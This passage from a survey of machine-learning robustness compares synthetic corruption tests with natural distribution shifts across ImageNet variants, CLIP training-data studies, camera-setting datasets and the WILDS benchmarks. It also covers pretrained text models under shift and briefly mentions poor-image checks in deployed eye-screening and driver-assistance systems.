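The team calculated each model's effective robustness on both corruptions and natural tests. Effective robustness is a model's accuracy on a test beyond what its ordinary accuracy predicts. The team then measured the correlation between the two scores, leaving out the standard networks. A correlation of 1 means the points lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means there is no linear relation.

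| Natural test | Correlation with effective robustness on corruptions |
|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 |
| ObjectNet | 0.06 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.02 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, single frames | 0.60 |
| YTBB-Robust, single frames | 0.50 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, worst nearby frame | 0.65 |
| YTBB-Robust, worst nearby frame | 0.52 |

The paper's main argument rests on the 0.24 correlation for ImageNetV2, which means robustness to corruptions accounts for only about 6% of the variation between models. The video correlations are much higher, perhaps because video frames are often blurred and compressed.

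The correlation of 0.24 may also understate the relation. Nearly all the models have an effective robustness within about two points of zero on ImageNetV2, and chance alone can move a score on 10,000 images by about one point. With so little real variation between models, even a true relation would produce a low correlation.

Comparing individual networks gives more convincing evidence. One ResNet-50 had trained directly on four of ImageNet-C's corruptions: Gaussian noise, contrast, motion blur and JPEG compression. It classified 51.8% of corrupted images correctly, compared with 40.5% for a ResNet-34 with about the same ordinary accuracy. This training gave it no advantage on the new photographs in ImageNetV2, where its effective robustness was 0.05 points and the ResNet-34's was 0.12. That is not very surprising, since ImageNetV2's photographs have no added noise or blur.

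Some single corruptions predict natural robustness better than the average across corruptions does. The correlation with ImageNetV2 is 0.56 for brightness and 0.08 for Gaussian noise, both measured on the saved ImageNet-C files. But a network trained on brightness changes had an effective robustness of −0.28 points on ImageNetV2, so developers can't rely on the correlation to choose which corruptions to train on.

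Training on larger and more varied data was the only intervention that improved robustness on several natural shifts, but the gains were small and inconsistent. On ImageNetV2, a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes gained 2.1 points of effective robustness, and several networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures gained 1.5. EfficientNet-L2, trained with Google's internal collection of 300 million images, gained 1.1 points, but a ResNet-101 trained on the same collection scored −0.23.

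To separate the effect of the number of training images from that of their variety, the team trained networks on random subsets of ImageNet, some as small as 1/32 of the full dataset, and on subsets with as few as 125 of its classes. Accuracy fell, but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 stayed the same. More images of the same kind therefore don't seem to help, though this may not hold for datasets larger than ImageNet, which these experiments didn't cover.

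A model can gain effective robustness and still become less accurate on shifted images. Adversarial training added an average of 6.7 points of effective robustness on the worst nearby frames of ImageNet-Vid-Robust. But it lowered ordinary accuracy so much that adversarially trained ResNet-50s were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than the plain ResNet-50.

### Renditions, blurry photographs, shops and clothes

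ImageNet's organisers had told their workers to choose photographs and leave out paintings and drawings. For ImageNet-R, Hendrycks and colleagues instead collected 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, including cartoons, origami, embroidery, tattoos and toys. They searched mainly on Flickr, with phrases such as "lighthouse cartoon". Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk picked out the correct pictures, then graduate students checked the labels and removed images that showed more than one class.

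Real Blurry Images is a set of 1,000 photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, which the team found by adding "blurry" to class names. It lets them compare real blur with the simulated blurs in ImageNet-C.

StreetView StoreFronts contains pictures of shops and other businesses from Google Street View, sorted into 20 types such as bakery, bank and pharmacy. The 200,000 training images come from the United States, Canada and Mexico, all taken in 2019 with a new camera system. Each shifted test set changes only the year, the camera or the country.

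The table gives error rates for ResNet-50 with ordinary training and with the two augmentation methods.

| Test | Ordinary (%) | AugMix (%) | DeepAugment (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, same 200 classes as ImageNet-R | 7.9 | 7.1 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| ImageNet-R | 63.9 | 58.9 | 57.8 | 53.2 |
| ImageNet-C, four simulated blurs | 65 | 54 | 55 | 45 |
| Real Blurry Images | 58.7 | 54.4 | 54.2 | 51.7 |
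| Storefronts, North America | 27.2 | 26.6 | 30.5 | – |
| Storefronts, France | 56.7 | 55.4 | 59.1 | – |

On ImageNet-R, combining both methods cut the error by 10.7 points and barely changed the error on ordinary photographs. On Real Blurry Images, every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped, including pretraining on ImageNet-21K and adding layers that relate distant parts of the picture. Some of these gains were only about two points, which chance could produce on 1,000 images, but none of these methods increased the error.

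The storefront results are very different. Photos from an older camera raised ResNet-50's error by only 1.4 points, and photos from earlier years raised it by at most 1.1, but testing on French storefronts doubled it. AugMix reduced the French error slightly, while DeepAugment increased it. Hendrycks and colleagues point to France's different architecture and shop designs, and signs in another language may matter too. They could keep each copy of the data for only 30 days, so they tested augmentation but not pretraining or larger models. More varied training data might still help with French shops.

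The fourth set, DeepFashion Remixed, tests whether a classifier can name the clothes in a photograph. Its 48,000 training images show garments at a medium size, partly hidden and without zoom. Each of the eight test sets changes the size, the amount hidden, the viewpoint or the zoom. One photograph may show several garments, so the score is mean average precision, which measures how well the classifier ranks pictures that contain a given garment above those that don't. ResNet-50 scored 77.6 under familiar conditions and averaged 55.1 across the eight shifts. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K raised both figures by 3.2, so the gap stayed at 22.5 points. AugMix raised the score under familiar conditions by 2.8 and the average across the shifts by 2.2, which widened the gap slightly.

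### Where the two studies agree

Taori and colleagues later added ImageNet-R and the DeepAugment networks to their comparison, and their measurements support the other team's. With DeepAugment and AugMix combined, effective robustness on ImageNet-R was 10.2 points for ResNet-50 and 11.2 for the larger ResNeXt-101. Neither network had any on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet.

Their wider analysis of ImageNet-R also contains evidence for each side. The correlation between robustness to corruptions and robustness on ImageNet-R was only 0.35 across all the models with special training or extra data, but 0.76 among models with robustness interventions other than adversarial training. A developer choosing between augmentation methods could therefore use ImageNet-C scores to learn something about performance on drawings, but not much about performance on ImageNetV2.

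The teams differ mainly in what they conclude from this. Hendrycks and colleagues treat the gains on renditions and blurry photographs as proof that synthetic tests track real robustness, although their own storefront and clothing results limit that claim. Taori and colleagues emphasise that the gains are not consistent across natural shifts, and the storefront and clothing results support them. The evidence fits a narrower conclusion than either team's, which is that gains on corruptions carry over to some natural shifts, but an average over many corruptions does not show which ones.

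The two teams also differ on training data. Taori and colleagues found that models trained on more data had up to 29.1 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-R. Hendrycks and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet-21K, which has about ten times as many labelled images, lowered ResNet-50's error only from 63.9% to 62.8%. Pretraining ResNeXt-101 on a billion Instagram pictures lowered its error from 57.5% to 24.2%. But both teams warn that this pretraining may have included renditions, because people post many drawings and toys on Instagram.

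### Does visual similarity explain the pattern?

Mintun and colleagues expected gains on artificial corruptions to carry over to real photographs that look similar. The blur results partly support this. DeepAugment and AugMix together cut the error by 20 points on simulated blur and by 7 on real blur, so about a third of the gain carried over. ImageNet-21K pretraining cut the error by 6 and 3.9 points, so about two thirds carried over. These fractions are rough because the two tests contain different classes, but some of the augmentation gain is probably specific to the way ImageNet-C makes its blur.

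Hendrycks and colleagues attribute the gain on ImageNet-R to texture. Networks trained on photographs rely heavily on surface textures such as fur or bark, which renditions replace and diverse augmentation distorts. A network that has learned to rely less on texture would do better on both kinds of image. Visual similarity explains the gain less well, because an embroidered lighthouse looks nothing like a photograph altered by AugMix.

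This fits the weaker result for adding speckle noise to the training images, which lowered the error by only 1.8 points. Training on pictures repainted in artistic styles lowered it by 5.4 points, slightly less than DeepAugment's 6.1, even though it should be the closest preparation for paintings. One adversarially trained network in the comparison by Taori and colleagues had 22.7 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-R and was 5.7 points more accurate than its counterpart without adversarial training. The small pixel changes used in its training don't look like drawings, and Taori and colleagues leave open why they helped.

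Blanking out random rectangles in the training pictures closely imitates a partly hidden garment, but in the clothing test it raised the score on heavily hidden clothes only from 41.2 to 42.6. Style training raised it to 43.2, even though it hides nothing.

Visual similarity is therefore neither enough for a gain to carry over nor always necessary. A better explanation may be that training helps when it stops a network from relying on a clue that the new images lack. That would also explain why distorting textures does little for French shops, which differ in layout and design. But this explanation is easy to apply after seeing the results. A stronger test would be to predict the gains first, for example from the minimal sample distance between a set of augmentations and a natural test set, and then measure them.

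### ImageNet-A: pictures that one network gets wrong

To build ImageNet-A for *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues downloaded pictures for 200 ImageNet classes from Flickr, the search engine DuckDuckGo and iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings. They ran two ResNet-50 classifiers on ten crops of each picture and deleted the picture if any crop was classified correctly or if either network gave the right class a probability above 15%. To keep the mistakes varied, they allowed each confusion, such as Persian cat for lynx, at most 15 times on the shortlist. They then picked out clear pictures by hand.

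The team started with 81,413 pictures for the dragonfly class. Keeping only those the networks misclassified left 8,925, and limiting how many showed the same confusion left 1,452. The team selected 80 of these. The whole set has 7,500 images. The team estimates that people classify about 90% of them correctly, while DenseNet-121 gets about 2%.

That 2% is informative because DenseNet-121 was not used to select the images. Ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% of standard ImageNet photographs from these classes right. If DenseNet-121's mistakes were unrelated to ResNet-50's, it should still have classified most of the set correctly. The networks evidently share weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues describe several, such as predicting a hummingbird from a hummingbird feeder. Classifiers also labeled different frames of a swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

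However, the score does not estimate how often a network fails in use, because the filter discarded pictures on which the networks did too well, including 89% of the dragonfly pictures. Taori and colleagues compare the sharp bend they found at ResNet-50's accuracy to what happened with Swag, a language test whose builders filtered it in a similar way. The best model scored 59% when Swag appeared, and two months later a new model reached 86%, slightly above a human expert's score.

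The methods that help on ImageNet-A differ from those that help on ImageNet-R. In tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, combining DeepAugment and AugMix raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A only from 2.2% to 3.9%, while pretraining on ImageNet-21K raised it to 11.4%. Pretraining on Instagram images raised ResNeXt-101's accuracy from 10.2% to 45.4%. Distorting textures during training probably does little for a network that mistakes the background for the object. Training on images of the object in more settings may help more.

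### CLIP and the contents of its training data

CLIP made much larger gains than any model in the 2020 comparison. It classifies a picture by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of a dog" and choosing the best match, so it needs no training on ImageNet's labels. CLIP models lose about 6 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, compared with 12 for most models trained on ImageNet, according to *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022).

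CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways, so Fang and colleagues considered five possible causes of its robustness: the number of training images, their variety, the use of captions in training, the use of captions when classifying, and the training objective, which pulls matching images and captions together and pushes mismatched ones apart. Earlier experiments with random fractions of a training set had already given evidence against the number of images as the cause.

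To test whether captions improve robustness, the team recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training images. They trained some networks on these images with the text and others with class labels. The caption-trained networks followed roughly the same line as ordinary ImageNet models, so captions alone did not add robustness. The best of these networks reached only 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet, so the comparison is less certain for strong models.

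In a second experiment, Fang and colleagues took 15 million captioned Flickr images and trained a network on the pictures alone. They then searched the captions for class names and used the matches as labels for further training. This procedure used no language model, yet it matched the performance of CLIP training. They conclude that the variety of the training images causes nearly all of CLIP's robustness. Captions help indirectly, because they let developers use varied images without paying people to label them.

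Varied training data might teach a network to recognise objects under conditions it has never seen, or it might simply include the test conditions. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) first checked training data for near duplicates of test images. The LAION-400M web collection contained near duplicates of 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white drawings, while ImageNet's training set contained near duplicates of only 0.04%. CLIP was also more accurate on drawings with close matches in its training data.

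They then removed those matches and trained CLIP again. Let s(t, x) be the similarity between a test image t and a training image x, as measured by an existing CLIP network. They deleted every web image x that was closer to some test image than anything in ImageNet's training set:

$$s(t,x) > \max_{x'\in\text{ImageNet}} s(t,x')$$

Removing close matches to the test images left CLIP's web training collection no closer to any test image than ImageNet was. For ImageNet-Sketch, removing 8.3 million images lowered accuracy from 50.2% to 44.8%. For ImageNet-R, removing 5.7 million lowered it from 72.9% to 69.5%. A standard ImageNet model with the same accuracy on ordinary images would score about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch, so close matches explained little of CLIP's advantage.

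But deleting the drawings most like the test pictures leaves many other drawings. A model could learn what dogs look like from photographs and how drawings represent objects from sketches of cats. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) found in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* that at least 6.4% of the images in the most heavily pruned collection from the 2023 experiment were still renditions.

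They therefore tried to remove renditions altogether. After labelling thousands of images by hand, they trained a classifier to separate photographs from renditions, mainly by whether fine texture was present. They applied it strictly to 200 million web images and got 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions. They also removed misplaced images from the test sets. The table compares CLIP models trained on 57 million images each.

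| Training images | Accuracy on photographs (%) | Accuracy on renditions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Random web images | 37.0 | 39.6 |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while accuracy on photographs rose slightly. The ratio between the first two models' rendition scores stayed similar for training sets of 4 to 57 million images, so the result is less likely to apply only to small training sets. The sorting was imperfect, so a few renditions probably remained among the photographs, and the effect of removing them all may be larger.

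Most of CLIP's success on drawings depends on training on other drawings, which contradicts the most natural reading of the 2023 result. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that web-scale training gives an illusion of generalisation to new kinds of image. "Illusion" seems too strong for natural photographs, since the model trained only on photographs had about the same effective robustness on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A as models trained on mixed web images.

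The cause of that remaining robustness is harder to identify. In the 2023 experiment, removing the web images closest to ObjectNet hardly changed accuracy on it (44.0% before, 43.7% after). But a web collection may still contain many photographs of chairs at odd angles that don't closely match any test picture. A classifier can find and remove drawings, but as Mayilvahanan and colleagues point out, the pictures in a set such as ImageNet-A don't form a category with such a clear boundary.

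### Changing the light and the camera

A third kind of test degrades images physically. To build ImageNet-ES, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a screen in a dark room and photographed them. They switched two ceiling lamps on or off and varied the camera's shutter speed, aperture and ISO setting, which controls the sensor's sensitivity to light. A high ISO setting produces real sensor noise, and a long exposure can wash out the picture. The set has 202,000 photographs.

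In one experiment, they finetuned a ResNet-50 on 1,000 original images. Adding DeepAugment, AugMix and some simple colour changes raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 51.0% to 57.4% but left it almost unchanged on ImageNet-ES (49.6% before, 49.1% after). When they instead replaced half the finetuning images with camera photographs from the validation part of ImageNet-ES, accuracy on ImageNet-ES rose to 55.8% and accuracy on ImageNet-C barely changed.

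Baek and colleagues take this as evidence that digital augmentation does not prepare a network for changes in lighting and camera settings. However, a second comparison in the same paper suggests the opposite. Hendrycks and colleagues' ResNet-50, trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, scored 61.4% across the manual camera settings, compared with 50.2% for a plain ResNet-50. With automatic exposure, the scores were 53.3% and 32.2%. The two networks scored nearly the same on the original pictures.

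Brief finetuning on 1,000 images is a much weaker use of augmentation than full training, so the second comparison is probably the better guide to what the methods can do. But Baek and colleagues list the released network as pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which could account for some of the gain.

Large pretrained models did better still. The largest DINOv2 model scored 79.6% across the manual settings, and a large CLIP model scored 77.6%. Both scored 94.7% on the original pictures, so they lost about 15 and 17 points. Some of that loss is unavoidable because certain settings left too little of the object visible. The paper gives no human accuracy for comparison.

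The camera settings mattered as much as the choice of model. At the best manual setting for each lighting condition, the plain ResNet-50 reached 80.1%, above DINOv2's average over all settings. Baek and colleagues chose these settings by their accuracy on the test pictures, so 80.1% shows what was possible rather than what a camera would achieve on its own.

A screen gives off its own light, which limits the effect of the lamps. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (Baek, Han and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced ImageNet-ES Diverse, with 192,000 photographs of objects that don't emit light, taken under six lighting arrangements. The objects are printed pictures (*Measurement Plasticity*, 2025). Prints make the lighting more realistic than a screen does, but they are flat and can't cast the shadows of a real object. Both sets were also photographed in an indoor studio, so they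 can't show whether ImageNet-C's simulated fog and snow are close enough to real weather.

Baek and colleagues used both sets to test a method called Lens, which adjusts the camera instead of the network. The camera takes several pictures of a scene at different settings, and the system keeps the one for which the classifier is most confident. Confidence can mislead, as it did when TENT adapted networks to LAION-C, but Lens uses it only to select a picture and leaves the network's weights unchanged. Lens improved accuracy by up to 47.58%, and choosing the settings well could make up for a fiftyfold difference in model size. Taking the pictures took as little as 0.16 seconds. That is quick for a fixed camera, but a car on a motorway travels about five metres in that time.

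## WILDS: tests drawn from records of real use

Most of the photographs in the natural tests described so far came from web searches. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, instead used ten datasets that already contained a shift, such as wildlife photographs from many cameras and tissue slides from several hospitals. They divided each dataset so that a model is tested on new places, later years or particular groups of people. They did this partly because a method that improved robustness on a standard image dataset had consistently reduced it on satellite images.

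Each example belongs to a domain, such as one camera or one hospital. Write P_d for the distribution of examples from domain d, and q_d for that domain's share of the data. The training and test data are then two mixtures:

$$P^{\text{train}}=\sum_d q_d^{\text{train}}P_d,\qquad P^{\text{test}}=\sum_d q_d^{\text{test}}P_d$$

In domain generalisation, the test domains don't appear in training. In subpopulation shift, they all appear in training but in different proportions, and the aim is to do well on each one, including the rare ones.

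### How the team divided the data

The table shows the splits for five of the ten datasets.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Animal species in a photograph | 243 cameras | 32 other cameras | 48 other cameras |
| Camelyon17 | Whether a patch of lymph node contains tumour | Three hospitals | A fourth hospital | A fifth hospital |
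| FMoW | Use of the land or building in a satellite image | 2002–2013 | 2013–2016 | 2016–2018 |
| Amazon | Star rating, from the text of a review | 1,252 reviewers | Other reviewers | Other reviewers |
| CivilComments | Whether an online comment is toxic | One set of articles | Other articles | Other articles |

Developers use the validation set to choose a model's settings and decide when to stop training. In most of these datasets, the validation data also differs from the training data, so developers can tune a model for unfamiliar cameras without using images from the test cameras. On Camelyon17, choosing settings with patches from the fourth hospital gave 70.3% accuracy at the fifth, compared with 65.8% when the settings were chosen with extra patches from the training hospitals.

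A model's accuracy at one new hospital is a poor guide to its accuracy at another. Koh and colleagues trained the Camelyon17 model ten times, changing only the random seed. Accuracy at the test hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points, and the validation scores were not a reliable way to pick out the good runs.

### Separating a shift from plain difficulty

A low score on new data may only mean that the new examples are harder. Most of the datasets therefore include a second, in-distribution test set. For iWildCam, this set contains 8,154 photographs that the training cameras took on other days.

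This comparison works well for iWildCam because the team assigned cameras to the splits at random, so neither group should be harder overall. It works less well when the test domains differ systematically. In another dataset, a model trained on European wheat fields has to find wheat heads in photographs from other continents. Wheat heads are harder to tell apart where farmers plant more densely, regardless of which fields the model was trained on.

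To control for this, Koh and colleagues trained another model on a mixture of the two kinds of data, keeping the amount of training data the same, and tested both models on the same new images. Write A(S, T) for the accuracy of a model trained on S and tested on T, and "mix" for the mixture. The total drop then splits into two parts:

$$A(\text{train},\text{train})-A(\text{train},\text{test})=\underbrace{A(\text{train},\text{train})-A(\text{mix},\text{test})}_{\text{difficulty}}+\underbrace{A(\text{mix},\text{test})-A(\text{train},\text{test})}_{\text{shift}}$$

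For wheat, accuracy was 77.1% on European fields and 49.6% elsewhere, while the model trained on the mixture scored 63.3% elsewhere. Of the 27.5-point drop, 13.8 points are therefore due to the other fields being harder and 13.7 to the shift. This split is approximate and probably understates the shift, because the model trained on the mixture saw fewer examples from the other fields than a model trained only on them would have.

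Differences in accuracy between groups are not always caused by the shift. Koh and colleagues also studied police records from New York, where the task was to predict whether a pedestrian stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon had one. Accuracy differed greatly between racial groups and between locations, but training specifically on the groups with the worst results did not help. They suspect that the records are noisier for some groups, possibly because of biased policing, and left the dataset out of WILDS.

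### Worst-group accuracy

For subpopulation shifts, the usual score is the accuracy on whichever group g the classifier handles worst:

$$\min_{g}\ \mathbb{P}\big(f(x)=y \mid (x,y)\in g\big)$$

Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 test comments mention no religion, and a classifier gets 96% of these right. Another 800 are harmless comments that mention Muslims, and it gets 55% of them right. The remaining 200 are toxic comments that mention Muslims, and it gets 90% of them right. Its average accuracy is (8,640 + 440 + 180)/10,000 = 92.6%, but its worst-group accuracy is only 55%, because it wrongly flags 45% of the harmless comments that mention Muslims.

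CivilComments uses eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. Koh and colleagues divide the comments that mention each identity into toxic and non-toxic, which gives 16 overlapping groups. Without that division, a classifier that flags harmless comments about one identity could get the same score as one that misses toxic comments about another. The groups depend on whom a comment mentions, not who wrote it, so the test can't detect bias against people who write in a particular dialect.

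Worst-group accuracy is noisy because the worst group is often small. The smallest of the 16 groups has 520 test comments, so chance could easily move its score by four points in either direction. Taking the lowest of 16 noisy scores also tends to give a result below the true minimum. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) reports that the worst-scoring CivilComments group tends to change when the test comments are resampled.

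### In-distribution and out-of-distribution scores

The models in the next table had ordinary training. The iWildCam score is macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for all species, so rare species count as much as common ones. The F1 score for a species is 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of the model's identifications of that species that are correct, and recall R is the share of that species' photographs that the model identifies correctly.

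| Dataset | Score | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Camelyon17 | Accuracy (%) | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| FMoW | Accuracy in the worst region (%) | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| Amazon | Average, then reviewer at the 10th percentile (%) | 71.9 | 53.8 |
| CivilComments | Average, then worst group (%) | 92.2 | 56.0 |

The FMoW comparison uses a model trained on a mixture of years, and the two text comparisons set an average against a low-scoring group.

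The choice of score matters a lot for iWildCam. Plain accuracy fell only from 75.7% to 71.6% on new cameras, so performance must have dropped mainly on species that appear in few photographs, which are often the ones conservationists most want to count.

On FMoW, the drop is concentrated in Africa. The model's accuracy on images from the training years was 69.1% in Africa, higher than in Europe, Asia or the Americas. On images from 2016 onwards, it fell to 32.3% in Africa, but only from 58.4% to 55.6% in Europe. Testing only on new years or only across regions would not have shown this. Koh and colleagues suggest that Africa may have changed more over the period, and that its mix of buildings differs from that of other regions.

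The Amazon gap is weak evidence that the classifier does worse on new users. With 75 reviews per person, accuracy is low for some reviewers by chance, and Koh and colleagues calculate that the 10th percentile would be 65.4% even if every reviewer were equally easy to classify. Chance therefore accounts for 6.5 of the 18.1 points. The 10th percentile was also low for reviewers who appeared in training, at 57.3%, only 3.5 points higher than for new ones. Most of the rest of the gap must come from lasting differences between reviewers, some of whom may write text that doesn't indicate their star rating.

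### Ordinary, group-robust and invariant training

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss ℓ, a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are. Group DRO, short for distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the average loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

$$\text{ERM: }\min_f \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)\qquad\quad \text{Group DRO: }\min_f\max_g\frac1{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)$$

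Invariance methods add a penalty, weighted by λ, to the average loss to discourage the model from relying on features that behave differently in different domains. CORAL penalises differences between domains in the means and covariances of the model's internal features. IRM, or invariant risk minimisation, penalises features for which the best final classifier differs between domains. If one hospital's staining gives tumours a purple tint, both penalties should push the model to rely less on purple.

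The next table gives out-of-distribution scores on the same measures as before.

| Dataset | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Camelyon17 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| FMoW | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| Amazon | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| CivilComments | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |

Only CivilComments shows a clear gain, and a much simpler change achieves nearly all of it. Training on equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments raised worst-group accuracy to 69.2%. Training for CORAL and IRM also sampled evenly from the groups, which probably explains their gains. On most datasets, tuning selected the smallest penalty weight available for these two methods, so the penalties seem to have hurt more than they helped.

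Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had reached a similar conclusion in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). They built DomainBed, which compares nine training methods on seven datasets under three rules for selecting the final model. When they implemented ordinary training carefully, it reached state-of-the-art performance across all seven datasets. They argue that a method is incomplete without a selection rule, because in real use nobody has labelled data from the new domain for choosing a model. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes most of the gains reported before DomainBed to inconsistent testing.

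DomainBed and WILDS gave different results on which validation data to use for selecting a model. In DomainBed, data from the training domains worked better than data from a new domain, while in WILDS, data from new domains worked as well or better. Koh and colleagues suggest that this is because DomainBed has few domains, which can be as different as cartoons and photographs, so success in one reveals little about success in another. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) raises the further problem that pretrained weights may leak information about the supposedly unseen domain. Web-scale training causes the same problem for ImageNet-R.

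### Pretrained text models under shift

Pretraining might make more difference than training methods do. *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared pretrained language models such as BERT with older kinds, including models based on simple word counts and LSTMs, which read a sentence one word at a time. Across seven text datasets, the pretrained models lost substantially less performance when the test data differed from the training data.

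Larger models were not always more robust, but more varied pretraining data could help. Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, could reduce robustness. In WILDS, Koh and colleagues used DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT, for both Amazon and CivilComments, so some of the gaps on those datasets may be specific to that model and not typical of pretrained models in general.

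In *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022) compared ten models and found that the pretrained ones were less robust than the older ones on noisy data. They also found that a filtering method known to improve generalisation to new distributions did not necessarily help with noise. These results limit the 2020 finding without contradicting it, since a model can handle clean text from a new source well and corrupted text badly.

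BOSS, a 2023 test suite, pairs one ordinary dataset with three shifted ones for each of five language tasks, according to *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025). *Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems* (2024) reports that models with higher scores on the ordinary BOSS data also tend to score higher on the shifted data. This resembles the pattern for ImageNetV2 and suggests that some of the apparent robustness of newer text models is general ability.

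### Have large models closed the gaps?

Large models have considerably raised the score on new cameras in iWildCam. Wizwand's *Multiclass Classification on iWildCam WILDS 2.0 (OOD)*, a list of published results, gives two macro F1 scores from 2022: 41.4 for a large vision transformer with ordinary training and 46.0 for one finetuned with the FLYP method. The FLYP score is close to the 47.0 that the 2020 model scored on familiar cameras. But a larger model presumably does better on familiar cameras too, so the gap between familiar and new cameras may remain.

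Web-scale pretraining alone is not enough for iWildCam or FMoW. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports that CLIP does poorly on both without finetuning and much better with it. Captioned web images probably include few night-time pictures of half-hidden duikers. In practice, accuracy still often drops at new camera sites. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) concludes from almost a decade of research that models "learn the cameras as much as the animals".

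Developers now pretrain large models on pathology slides, but these models still encode which hospital a slide came from. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten such models and found this in all of them. When a classifier built on their features got a cancer type wrong, it was typically because the image resembled images of other cancer types from the same centre. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) measured how accurately a simple classifier could identify the biological class and the hospital from a model's features. The accuracies were 98.2% for class and 99.9% for hospital with a model called UNI, and 97.1% and 91.3% with CONCHv1.5. A classifier can ignore the hospital information, but nothing in the features prevents it from using that information as a shortcut.

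Results for the older kind of network have not improved. In *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), a DenseNet-121 trained in the standard way on Camelyon17 scored 96.6% on familiar hospitals but 78.7% and 67.3% on the two new ones.

Progress on CivilComments has been slow. The highest worst-group accuracy in *UNMASK* (2026) is 72.1%, for a version of RoBERTa, only about two points above Group DRO's in 2020. Prompting general-purpose language models has not easily solved the problem either. Many of the models in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) classified barely more than 50% of the comments correctly. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* found no significant gain in worst-group accuracy from automatically improving the prompts, including with GPT-4o-mini, which is far behind the best models of late 2026.

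The highest achievable score is also unclear. At least ten crowd workers judged each comment, and the majority decided the label. If the workers disagreed more often about comments that mention certain groups, even a perfect reader would score lower on those groups.

### WILDS as a stand-in for deployment

Koh and colleagues kept only shifts that lowered performance substantially. They found no substantial drop when a model named the kinds of object in driving scenes under different weather, times and locations, and only modest drops for many other shifts in Amazon and Yelp reviews. Because the shifts were selected this way, WILDS, like MNIST-C, can't be used to estimate how often real shifts hurt performance.

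The large number of test examples also makes some results look more certain than they are. The 85,054 test patches in Camelyon17 come from ten slides at one hospital, which the team picked because its patches looked the most distinctive. *PRISM* (2026) points out that each hospital's tumour patches are concentrated in two or three slides. Testing on a different hospital, or even a few different patients, could produce a quite different score. The iWildCam test is less affected, but its 42,791 photographs still come from only 48 cameras. In its own camera tests, *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) estimates uncertainty by resampling whole camera sites where possible.

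Some simplifications make the tests easier than real use. Half of the Camelyon17 patches contain tumour, whereas the mix of tumour and normal patches on real slides is usually very unbalanced. The iWildCam team removed test photographs of species that did not appear in training, but a camera in a new forest may well photograph an unfamiliar species. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) makes similar assumptions in its main experiments, then relaxes them because practitioners may not know in advance which species live at a site.

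Other rules make the tests harder than they need to be. The baseline models for iWildCam don't use MegaDetector, a widely available program that finds the animal in a picture, and they classify each photograph separately even though the cameras take them in bursts. The main Camelyon17 ranking forbids altering the colours of training images, although Koh and colleagues cite work in which stain augmentation closed the gap on a similar dataset. These rules make it easier to compare general-purpose training methods, but a hospital choosing a system would want to know how well it works with every available fix.

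The datasets also test only a system's predictions, not how well it works after release, when staff have to take the pictures and act on the results. Most of the CivilComments data comes from a single year, so it can't be used to test how well a classifier works as insults change.

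## Poor images in deployed systems: eye screening in Thailand and driver assistance

Once an image classifier is in use, someone has to deal with the pictures that are too poor to classify. Google's software for detecting diabetic eye disease, which it tried out in Thai clinics, and Tesla's driver assistance both check for such images. In Thailand, the check rejected so many photographs that it disrupted the clinics' work. The US road safety regulator is concerned that Tesla's check reacts too late or not at all.

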